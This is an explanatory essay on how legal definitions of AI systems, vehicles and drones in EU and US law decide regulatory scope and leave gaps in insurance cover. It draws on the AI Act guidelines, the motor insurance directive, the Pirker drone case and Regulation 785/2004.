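# How statutory definitions of AI, drones and automated vehicles create unintended scope and insurance gaps

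## How a legal definition decides who is regulated, who must insure and who is paid

Laws that regulate a technology usually open with definitions. The European Union's AI Act applies to an "AI system", aviation law to an "unmanned aircraft" (the legal name for a drone), and road traffic law to a "vehicle" or, more recently, an "automated vehicle". Whether a machine meets the definition decides whether its maker or user has to register it, test it or hold a licence. It often also affects who pays when the machine hurts somebody, because legislators, courts and insurers use the same or similar words to settle that question, so a definition that officials wrote to keep drones away from airports can matter years later in a dispute over a hospital bill.

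The word "coverage" causes trouble in these disputes because it has two meanings. A law covers a machine if it applies to it, and a policy covers an accident if the insurer will pay. The legal scholars Faure and Li (2022) use the word both ways in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*. They warn that too wide a definition of AI would leave many parties "covered" by regulation, and elsewhere they write of "insurance coverage". A law can easily apply to a machine that isn't insured, or the reverse, so it helps to use "scope" for the things and people a law applies to, and "cover" or "insurance cover" for the losses an insurance policy will pay for.

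### From the statute to the payment

Up to five steps lie between a statutory definition and a payment to a victim.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A statute defines a thing | A machine, with facts such as its weight, speed or use | Inside the law's scope, or outside it |
| 2. A liability rule says who pays for harm | An accident, the harm, and often proof of carelessness | A person who owes the victim money, or nobody |
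| 3. A duty to insure may attach | A machine or activity inside the scope | A person who must hold a policy for at least a set sum |
| 4. An insurer writes a policy with its own definitions and exclusions | The debt from step 2 and the facts of the accident | Payment, or refusal |
| 5. A guarantee fund may step in | A victim with no insurer to pay, and the reason why | Payment from the fund, or nothing |

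Steps 3 and 5 exist only where a legislature has created them, and most products have neither. Motor insurance has all five steps. The European Union's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), as amended in 2021, contains most of the chain. For step 1, it defines a vehicle as a motor vehicle that travels on land but not on rails, runs only on mechanical power, and has a design speed above 25 km/h, or above 14 km/h if it weighs more than 25 kg. Trailers count too, but wheelchairs intended only for disabled people do not. Meeting this definition is the trigger, the fact that creates a legal duty. For step 3, every member state must ensure that insurance covers liability for the use of such a vehicle. "Use" means any use consistent with the vehicle's function as transport at the time of the accident, on any terrain, whether it is moving or parked.

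Step 2 depends on national law. According to EUR-Lex's *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, the EU's official summary, the directive leaves civil liability and the award of compensation to the member states. A national law may require the victim to prove carelessness, or it may impose strict liability, which is responsibility for harm without such proof. This difference matters because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the national rule requires carelessness and the driver was careful, neither the driver nor the insurer owes anything, even if the policy is valid.

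At step 4 insurers write the contracts, but the directive limits how they can treat victims' claims. An insurer cannot refuse to pay an injured third party on the ground that the driver had no permission to use the vehicle, had no licence, or had let the vehicle fall below the legal safety requirements. The victim can also claim from the insurer without first pursuing the driver. At step 5 a national body compensates people injured by an unidentified or uninsured vehicle, and since the 2021 amendments a similar body has had to pay when the insurer goes bankrupt.

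Leaving aside hit-and-run cases and bankrupt insurers, the fund pays only when a vehicle's owner should have had insurance and did not. The owner of a machine that falls just short of being a "vehicle" never had that duty, so the victim loses both the insurer and the fund, and may be able to claim only from the person who was using the machine. A formal exemption usually leaves the victim with somebody to claim from. A member state may excuse some vehicles from the duty, for example those it does not admit to public roads, but it must then generally treat them as uninsured, so victims can still claim from the fund. It may close the fund to them only for accidents in places the public cannot enter.

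### Why some insurance is compulsory, and what limits it

Faure and Li use a robot waiter to explain the basic kinds of insurance. If the robot collapses and ruins the restaurant's plates and carpet, the owner bears the loss, and first-party insurance would cover it. If the plates land on a guest, spoil her dress and burn her skin, the owner may owe her compensation, which liability insurance (also called third-party insurance) would cover. Whether the owner needs liability insurance depends on who is liable. The developer would probably be liable if the software design was flawed, and the owner if they had ignored the instructions.

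People buy insurance voluntarily when a possible loss is large relative to what they own. A restaurateur who can afford a new carpet, for example, may insure only against losses above €100,000. The law makes liability insurance compulsory so that injured people can be paid even when the person who harmed them owns too little. Someone with €20,000 who might cause €1 million of harm has no financial reason to insure for more than €20,000, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. Victims bear the remaining loss, and the person has less reason to take care. Compulsory insurance deals with the unpaid debt and, at least in theory, encourages care, because the insurer will assess the risk and charge for it. Driving is the standard example, because drivers can do great damage and many have few assets.

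Faure and Li conclude that a legislature should impose a duty to insure only where evidence points to both serious damage and insolvency. A definition that picks out dangerous machines, or machines that need testing, will not necessarily pick out people who cannot pay for the harm they do. Using it to trigger the duty can make a wealthy company buy a policy it does not need while missing a poor one. Faure and Li also note that if no insurer will sell the policy, the duty works as a ban and insurers in effect become the licensing authority.

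Even a valid insurance policy can leave a victim short, for two reasons that are often confused. The first is a cap on liability, above which nobody owes the victim anything. The international conventions on nuclear accidents require operators to hold insurance or other financial security up to such a cap. The second is a limit on the duty to insure. A legislature can leave liability unlimited and set only a minimum sum insured, so that the wrongdoer personally owes anything above the sum insured. The EU motor insurance directive sets the minimum at €6.45 million per accident for personal injury, or €1.3 million per injured person, plus €1.3 million per accident for property. The first five-year review period ends on 22 December 2026, after which the European Commission has six months to adjust the sums to consumer prices. Member states can set higher minimums. Germany requires €7.5 million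 for personal injury, according to its financial regulator, BaFin, which still advises drivers to consider what a collision with a full bus could cost.

An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the cover, whatever the amount. British law overrides many such clauses in motor policies. Under *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 148* (1988), a restriction based on the driver's age or health, the condition of the vehicle, or the time and area of use has no effect on the liabilities that drivers must insure. *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 151* (1988) obliges the insurer to pay a victim's court judgment, up to £1.2 million for property damage, even when it could have cancelled the policy. The insurer may then recover money from the customer.

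Other restrictions remain valid. In the High Court's *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017), a charity for road crash victims objected to policies that insure a car only for "social, domestic and pleasure" use, which the judge called a common form of limitation. Someone who carries goods for pay under such a policy is driving uninsured, because the duty at step 3 extends to the delivery trip and the policy at step 4 does not. The victim is still compensated at step 5 by the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which every authorised motor insurer must join and fund. The bureau has compensated victims of uninsured drivers since 1946, and Insurance Law Monthly's *Conditions limiting the use of a motor vehicle* describes it as the fallback source when an insurer has a valid defence under the policy. In a field with the same mismatch but no such bureau, the victim would have only a claim against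 the driver.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

A legal definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that the purpose does give reason to regulate. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that rules are likely to be both because they generalise. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible but excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits many reckless adults.

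The best-known illustration comes from a 1957 Harvard lecture by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the aeroplane example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the US Supreme Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal statute.

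The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller disputed Hart's view that a rule clearly applies to the core cases of its words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody could say whether the rule against vehicles applied without asking what it was for. Schauer replies that the example has force only because the truck is obviously a vehicle. Had the patriots wanted to plant poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. A rule can therefore cause trouble because a word is unclear, as with roller skates, or because a clear word produces a silly result. Sharper drafting can help with the first problem but may make the second more frequent.

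Suppose the park authority, to settle arguments over its vehicle ban, defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. Any park keeper could apply this definition, and it removes most doubts, but it is both too narrow and too broad. It lets a helicopter on skids land among the picnickers and stops a child from driving a large battery-powered toy car. Course notes from Pomona College use the same two cases in discussing Hart.

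The thresholds in the EU motor directive can also require insurance for one machine while exempting another that could hit someone harder. A 24 kg machine with a design speed of 25 km/h meets neither of the directive's tests and falls outside its scope, while a 30 kg machine with a design speed of 15 km/h meets the second test and needs insurance. Yet at full speed, and without a rider, the lighter machine carries more than twice the kinetic energy (about 580 joules against 260), which is a rough guide to how hard it hits someone. If the purpose is to protect people from being run down, the definition treats these two machines the wrong way round. Any pair of cut-offs will produce some reversals near the edge, so this example doesn't prove that the thresholds are bad, and it doesn't show how many machines are near the edge.

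Schauer points out that a rule that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule looks like modest common sense, but using the same rule to keep out bears and pigs looks more like making a new one. Judges who share that instinct will be slower to extend a definition that is too narrow than to make exceptions to one that is too broad. Insurance is another reason for caution about departing from the wording. Insurers set a premium by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, and Faure and Li stress that insurers need to know in advance who can be liable for what. A court that reinterprets a definition after an accident, in light of its purpose, may reach a fairer result for that victim but also impose a risk that nobody priced.

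### Breadth in a duty and breadth in an exclusion

A wide definition helps victims when it appears in a duty to insure, because more people must hold a policy and more victims can claim from an insurer. It also makes some harmless users pay premiums for cover they do not need, which is the complaint about reading "vehicle" widely enough to include a ride-on lawnmower. In an exclusion, a wide definition harms victims because it lets the insurer refuse claims involving more kinds of machine. A wedding photography company found this when its drone injured a guest and its policy excluded harm from "aircraft".

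Suppose a legislature defines "AI system" broadly because it thinks regulating too much is safer than regulating too little, and an insurer copies that definition into an exclusion in its ordinary business policies. A firm whose scheduling software barely meets the definition then has less cover when it renews its policy. The broad definition ends up harming the people the legislature meant to protect.

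If the law also makes insurance compulsory for AI systems, the firm must hold cover that its usual policy excludes. Whether that insurance pays the firm's victims then depends on whether the law overrides the exclusion. British motor insurance law overrides many exclusions, but only for liabilities that the Road Traffic Act requires drivers to insure. A wider duty to insure therefore adds policies and increases the range of liabilities for which a legislature can stop insurers from relying on exclusions. Where the duty does not apply, the insurer's own definition decides the claim.

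## What the EU and US definitions of AI take in and leave out

Several AI laws, including the European Union's, take their definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The wording that the OECD adopted in November 2023 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A separate sentence adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after release. That sentence only describes AI systems, but the EU's legislators put it in the definition itself, where it looks like a condition that a system must meet.

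Article 3(1) of the AI Act has seven elements. The middle column below gives the interpretation in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
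| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control | Tools that people work entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning during use, which is optional | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded, or that an observer can deduce from behaviour | Almost nothing |
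| "infers" how to generate outputs | The builders used machine learning, or logic applied to encoded knowledge | Most ordinary software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output, introduced by "such as" | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An active effect on objects, data flows or other software | Very little |

A pocket calculator meets six of these elements fairly easily and falls outside the Act's scope only because the definition requires that a system "infers". The calculator is a machine, and it produces an answer that nobody specified in advance, which is enough autonomy under the Commission's test. The definition does not require it to adapt. Its implicit objective is correct arithmetic, and its output is a number, which can influence a virtual environment if somebody feeds it into another program.

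The law firm Linklaters makes a similar complaint about autonomy in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, arguing that most programs run by themselves once written. Word, for example, runs without any continuing help from Microsoft. The firm also points out that "varying levels" and "may" make it hard to tell which elements of the definition are compulsory.

### What counts as inference

The Commission interprets "infers" as referring mainly to how the system was built. In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from data. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. In logic-based systems, experts write down facts and rules, and the program derives new conclusions from them. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

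The second family is hard to reconcile with recital 12, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the definition. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and an expert system's rules come from people. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, called this a contradiction in the recital and said the guidelines had magnified it.

The Commission then lists four classes of software that may fall outside the definition, although some of them infer "in a narrow manner". Basic data processing, the easiest exclusion to accept, covers databases that sort customers, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that chart sales without recommending anything. Simple prediction covers programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's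 example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. The fourth class is software for improving mathematical optimisation, including machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or shares out a satellite's bandwidth.

The chess program is a poor example of what the definition leaves out. The Commission's own list of logic-based AI techniques includes "search and optimisation methods", and looking ahead through chess moves is a search. EU legislators have since classed the same techniques as AI in an annex added to the Act in July 2026. The annex sorts AI systems into types so that testing bodies can state their expertise, and its first technology code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. The annex does not amend Article 3(1), but a court would have reason to prefer it to non-binding guidance.

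The Commission's reasons for its exclusions have drawn as much criticism as the exclusions themselves. It treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only "basic data processing". It can also exclude a system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically relies on machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a method's age should be irrelevant. Data Protection Report suggests, more sympathetically, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. That would justify leaving out a long-used weather model, but it is less convincing for lending, where decades of experience with a method teach lenders much more about losses on bad loans than about the people they wrongly refused.

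### Regression, inside and outside the definition

The most consequential dispute is over regression, a statistical method that long predates the AI boom. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, by multiplying each known value by a weight and adding the results. Logistic regression does the same and then converts the total into a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In both, a computer chooses the weights that best fit past cases.

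The guidelines exclude from the definition systems used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report took this as a sign that regression itself could be excluded. It noted that lenders use regression to score consumers and that life and health insurers use it in underwriting, which means many systems that would otherwise carry heavy duties could fall outside the Act.

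ICCL reads the same passage more narrowly, as excluding software that makes a calculation run better. A later paragraph distinguishes this from adjusting a "decision making" model. On this reading, logistic regression is outside the Act when it speeds up a simulation but inside it when it helps decide who receives a welfare benefit. This reading fits the paragraph's heading and examples, which all concern computing performance, and it keeps in scope a use that the legislators listed by name. It also means that nobody can classify the method without knowing its use, although Article 3(1) is written as a definition of a kind of machine.

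### Two scorecards with the same weights

Suppose two lenders use the same scorecard to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The score starts at −3. It rises by 0.8 for each payment missed in the past year and by 0.5 if the applicant has held the current job for less than a year. The formula for logistic regression turns the score z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with two missed payments and a new job scores −3 + 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.9, so the default probability is about 29%. With one missed payment, the score would be −1.7 and the probability about 15%. Both lenders refuse anyone whose default probability is above 20%.

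The first lender obtained its weights by running logistic regression on 50,000 old loans. The second lender's credit committee chose its weights from experience and happened to arrive at the same numbers, so both lenders give every applicant the same answer.

On the most natural reading, only the first lender has an AI system. Its weights come from labelled past cases, as the spam filter's do, while the second lender's scorecard consists of rules defined solely by people. The first lender could dispute this reading by citing the passage on regression and the method's long use. A regulator could also treat the second lender's scorecard as an expert system, because it applies the encoded knowledge of experienced lenders to new cases, though a short sum seems very different from the reasoning engines that the Commission describes.

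On the day of the decision, the applicant faces the same risk at both lenders. If the scorecard is unfair to people who change jobs often, it is equally unfair at both. The risks differ only in how the weights were set and how they may change. The first lender's old loans may reflect the bias of earlier loan officers, and it may refit its weights every year without close review. The second lender's committee may also be prejudiced, but an auditor would have no dataset in which to look for those prejudices.

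These differences are a better reason to give the lenders different duties than to leave one out of the law, and the Act already has a way to vary the duties. Article 10, as amended in 2026, applies its full data quality rules to high-risk systems built by training models. For other high-risk systems, it applies those rules only to the data used in testing. If the legislators had regulated all automated credit scores, the committee's scorecard would have been covered, with fewer data duties than a trained model.

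### The filter of high-risk uses

The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1) to face no regulatory requirements, because the Act's main obligations apply to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few uses with transparency rules. High-risk systems are either AI in products that EU safety law already regulates or AI for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, policing, border control and essential services.

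Credit scoring is on that list. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, on the Commission's help site, gives a high-risk example in which a system scores a person's creditworthiness from income and payment behaviour to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. The example starts with "An AI system", so it doesn't settle whether the committee's scorecard is one. Nor does the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which repeats that a system must first meet Article 3(1) and refers the reader back to the 2025 guidelines. The scorecard can therefore be put to a listed high-risk use without being a high-risk AI system.

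The list of high-risk uses also has abrupt boundaries, some of them in insurance. AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance is high-risk. AI that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or works out how much to pay, falls outside that entry, although the service desk accepts that the result may affect how people benefit from their insurance. An algorithm that wrongly rejects a patient's claim may do more harm than one that sets a premium slightly too high. The entry covers only life and health insurance, so it also leaves out software that prices motor insurance.

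Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes a further exception for listed uses, which covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about the applicant's eligibility cannot. The exception is of little use for credit scorecards because it excludes systems that profile individuals.

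Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends largely on its "intended purpose", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Commission's draft tries to stop providers from avoiding high-risk status through wording alone. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May 2026, with comments due by 23 June.

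Whether the high-risk duties apply also depends on when a system was released. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply must comply only after a significant change in design, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If two lenders buy identical scorecards, one released in November 2027 and the other released as a new product in January 2028, only the second has to comply from the start.

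Linklaters suggests that the vague definition may not matter much in practice. It calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" because the important duties concern a few uses, and the sophisticated technology those uses need will often clearly be an AI system. This is a good response to the concern that the definition covers too much. A company whose stock-control software barely meets Article 3(1) has little to do beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the 2026 amendment softened. The argument is weaker against the concern that the definition covers too little, because a simple calculation can be enough for credit scoring, which is one of the highly regulated uses. When simple methods are used for such serious decisions, the vague definition can leave it unclear whether the Act's heaviest duties apply, and these carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

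The reply also depends on Article 3(1) always being applied with its second filter. A contract that copies only the definition applies it at its full breadth, as happens when insurers use the OECD's wording in exclusions.

### The 2026 change to "safety component"

The route for regulated products has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale. The original Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, but it did not define "safety function".

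The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a definition under which a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The reason given in the preamble is that the old wording risked extending high-risk status "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach".

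Article 6 has three new paragraphs on safety components and outside assessment. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its use. A product does not count as needing outside assessment if the assessment is required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

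DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) illustrates the test with two features of industrial equipment. AI that optimises energy use may not count as a safety component if its failure would only waste power, while AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown does count. An energy optimiser that could itself cause overheating is also a safety component, because its failure would endanger people even though its purpose is efficiency. The amendment leaves this failure test in place, so it narrows the scope less than its preamble suggests and mainly helps companies whose products have convenience features that cannot hurt anybody.

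The new text is less clear about damage to property alone. For example, the failure of AI that tunes a commercial boiler for efficiency could ruin the boiler without endangering people. That AI seems to be a safety component under the definition, which still refers to endangering the safety of "persons or property". But the new exclusion for performance features suggests that it isn't, and the paragraph that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety. A court could reconcile these provisions either way. The answer may matter for liability as well as regulation, because liability claims commonly involve property damage.

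The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The revised definition already applies, but the new paragraphs in Article 6 apply only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties for high-risk AI in products start on the same day, a year later than planned. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

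### Why the Act leaves cars and aircraft to other laws

A self-driving car's software easily meets the definition in Article 3(1), and the Commission uses it as an example of AI prediction. Yet almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply to it, because of how Annex I divides product safety laws into two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's duties apply alongside the older product law. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to products covered by Section B, which includes EU laws on motor vehicle approval, tractors, motorcycles, railways, ships' equipment and unmanned aircraft.

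Only the classification rule, a new article on testing in real conditions, and a set of final provisions apply to Section B products. Many of the final provisions amend the vehicle and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. The software in a car can therefore be a "high-risk AI system" while the car's manufacturer has none of the usual duties of a high-risk provider. The requirements are supposed to come through vehicle law instead, and the timing depends on the progress of each sector's rules.

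The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's direct duties no longer apply to AI in factory equipment. It also ordered the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, that date was chosen to avoid a "legal gap". The Omnibus sets no comparable deadline for cars or drones.

For anyone drafting a contract or liability rule, the term "high-risk AI system" is therefore a poor guide to which machines the Act's controls apply to. A clause covering systems "classified as high-risk" could include a car's braking software, which a clause covering systems subject to the Act's high-risk requirements would exclude.

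### The Act's one insurance duty

The Act does not require the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, or the organisation that uses it, to hold liability insurance. The duty to insure falls on notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products and AI systems before sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, these bodies must take out "appropriate liability insurance for their conformity assessment activities", unless the member state assumes liability or does the checking itself.

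This insurance covers the notified body's own mistakes. If the body carelessly approves a dangerous medical device, its policy may help compensate patients, provided national law makes it liable to them. The policy pays nothing if the manufacturer alone was at fault. Unlike the EU motor insurance directive, the Act sets no minimum amount of cover.

Most of the uses listed in Annex III do not involve a notified body, because outside checks there currently apply only to biometric systems such as facial recognition. The Act therefore requires nobody to carry insurance for a credit scorecard. A refused applicant who suffers a loss must rely on national liability law and any insurance the lender chose to buy. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

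### American laws: decisions, computing power and revenue

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, used the OECD's wording without the parts on autonomy and adaptiveness. Leaving them out made little difference, since they exclude almost nothing in the EU version. Like the EU, Colorado relied on a second filter, which classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care or insurance. This included insurance of any kind, so software that prices motor cover could be high-risk in Colorado when it would not be in the EU.

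The Colorado act also listed technologies that would not normally be high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spam filters, unless they made or substantially influenced a consequential decision. This handles spreadsheets more neatly than the Commission's approach, because it depends on how a spreadsheet affects people rather than how long people have used spreadsheets. It would still have missed the committee's scorecard, because a high-risk system had to be an AI system that "infers". The legislature began reworking the act before its duties applied, and in August 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of a drafting technique than of what a Colorado company must do today.

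California and New York regulate developers of the most powerful models, and the definition of AI has very little effect on which developers are covered. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines an AI model in broad OECD-style terms, then defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates.

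New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill that the legislature first passed in June 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Revenue is easier to check from accounts, but training spending is a better indicator of danger because a new company can spend heavily long before it earns anything.

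These thresholds leave out small developers on purpose. A bakery falls far below both, so nobody has to decide whether its ordering software "infers". SB 53 is concerned with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Computing power is only a stand-in for a model's ability to cause them. As training methods improve, a model below the computing threshold can do what once took a model above it, so under-inclusion is predictable. To address this, SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

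The revenue threshold would also be a poor way to decide who must buy insurance, which neither law makes compulsory. Faure and Li would require insurance only of people who may cause serious harm and be unable to pay for it. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would cover the companies most able to pay and exclude small start-ups that cannot.

The widest American definition came in a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The last term covered computing processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produce a score, classification or recommendation and materially influence or replace a human decision. The first lender's scorecard fits that description, and the committee's might count as data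 analytics. Such a broad definition would have protected applicants in a law that imposes duties, but because this bill suspended the states' rules, it threatened to remove their protection, much as a wide definition in an insurance policy exclusion removes cover.

In the United States the states supervise insurance, and their commissioners act together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association objected to the moratorium in a 2025 letter to the Senate, partly because of the definition. It argued that the definition went well beyond machine learning and covered ordinary analytical tools that insurers use, such as calculations, simulations and forecasts. A state rule about how insurers set prices could then have counted as a rule about AI, which the state could no longer enforce. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

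## Drones: the words "aircraft" and "model aircraft" in insurance law

Drones came under aviation law because legislators had defined "aircraft" broadly decades before consumers could buy drones, and regulators applied that definition to them. *The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union* (Truxal and Scott, 2024) traces legal provision for pilotless aircraft to a 1929 amendment to the Paris Convention, an early treaty on air navigation, which let an aircraft fly over another state without a pilot only by special authorisation. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation today, keeps that rule almost unchanged. The rule protects states from unauthorised flights over their territory and does not cover who should insure a small camera drone. Insurance law settled that question with words that drafters had chosen for crewed aeroplanes.

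### Pirker and the American word "aircraft"

A US federal statute defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in ...". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, defines it similarly in its own rules. The case that tested whether these definitions cover a model plane arose in October 2011, when Raphael Pirker flew a small powered foam glider around the University of Virginia, filming for an advertising agency that paid him. The FAA alleged that he had flown it low over people and through a tunnel with moving cars, and demanded $10,000 under the rule against careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

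In March 2014 an administrative law judge dismissed the penalty. The judge reasoned that under the FAA's interpretation, somebody who threw a paper plane or a toy balsa glider would be operating an aircraft. The judge also noted that for three decades the FAA had only asked model flyers to follow voluntary guidelines. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in these cases, reversed the decision in November 2014, holding that the definitions cover any device that flies, crewed or uncrewed. It sent the question of whether Pirker had been careless back to the judge, and Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting fault.

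The Board's ruling concerned one rule, where reading "aircraft" broadly makes sense because a reckless pilot can hurt people with a foam glider. Other duties that depend on the same word suit small drones badly. For example, an aircraft must normally carry its airworthiness certificate on board, which makes little sense for a drone the size of a dinner plate.

In a 2012 statute, Congress had already barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown for recreation under the guidelines of a body such as the Academy of Model Aeronautics. But the statute defined a model aircraft as a kind of unmanned aircraft, which meant that model aircraft were still aircraft. The definition covered only those flown within sight and for hobby or recreation, so Pirker's paid flight would not have qualified.

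*Is It A Bird?* (Kalar, 2016) credits the Pirker ruling with giving the FAA its authority over drones. It reports that the agency then required hobbyists to register anything they flew that weighed between 0.55 and 55 pounds (about 250 grams to 25 kg), including models they had owned for years. The FAA also shut more than 36 model flying sites within 30 miles of Washington's airport, some of them long established, and the Academy went to court.

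In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for model aircraft in a separate challenge by a hobbyist, John Taylor, because the 2012 statute had forbidden new rules of that kind. Congress restored registration that December. In 2018 it repealed the 2012 special rule and replaced it with a narrower exception for recreational flyers who meet a list of safety conditions.

None of this made insurance compulsory, and federal law still does not require the ordinary owner of a small drone to hold liability insurance. The breadth of "aircraft" affected American insurance mainly through private contracts, because general business policies had long excluded harm from aircraft, as the wedding photography company found.

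### A European insurance duty written for airlines

European law attaches an insurance duty to the word "aircraft". The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) obliges air carriers and aircraft operators to insure their liability for passengers, baggage, cargo and third parties. Legislators adopted it after the attacks of September 2001, and it took effect in 2005. The insured risks include war, terrorism, hijacking and sabotage.

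The minimum cover for harm to third parties rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off mass, through ten bands. It ranges from 0.75 million special drawing rights (SDR) for aircraft under 500 kg to 700 million SDR for those of 500 tonnes or more. The SDR is an international reserve asset whose value follows a basket of currencies. The British government used a rate of £1.04 to the SDR in its 2016 and 2022 assessments of drone insurance, which puts the lowest minimum at £780,000. In euros it is roughly 0.9 million, about a seventh of the EU minimum for injuries in a motor accident.

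A 2 kg drone and a 499 kg light aeroplane therefore need the same minimum insurance cover. The weight bands suit a regulator concerned mainly with distinguishing business jets from airliners.

The regulation does not define "aircraft" or "model aircraft". It exempts kites, captive balloons, parachutes, foot-launched machines such as hang gliders, and "model aircraft with an MTOM [maximum take-off mass] of less than 20 kg", but it does not mention unmanned aircraft. Drone operators therefore have to work out whether a drone is a model aircraft to know whether the duty to insure applies.

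Even the 20 kg figure is awkward to apply. The regulation takes an aircraft's MTOM from its certificate of airworthiness, which most drones do not have. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guide *Regulations on UAS (drone) explained*, drones that fly in the lowest-risk category never need certification. The regulation also presumes that whoever registered the aircraft is its operator, but under EU drone rules operators normally register themselves rather than their drones. A court could work around both problems by using the manufacturer's stated weight and asking who controlled the flight, but they show how closely the drafters had crewed aircraft in mind.

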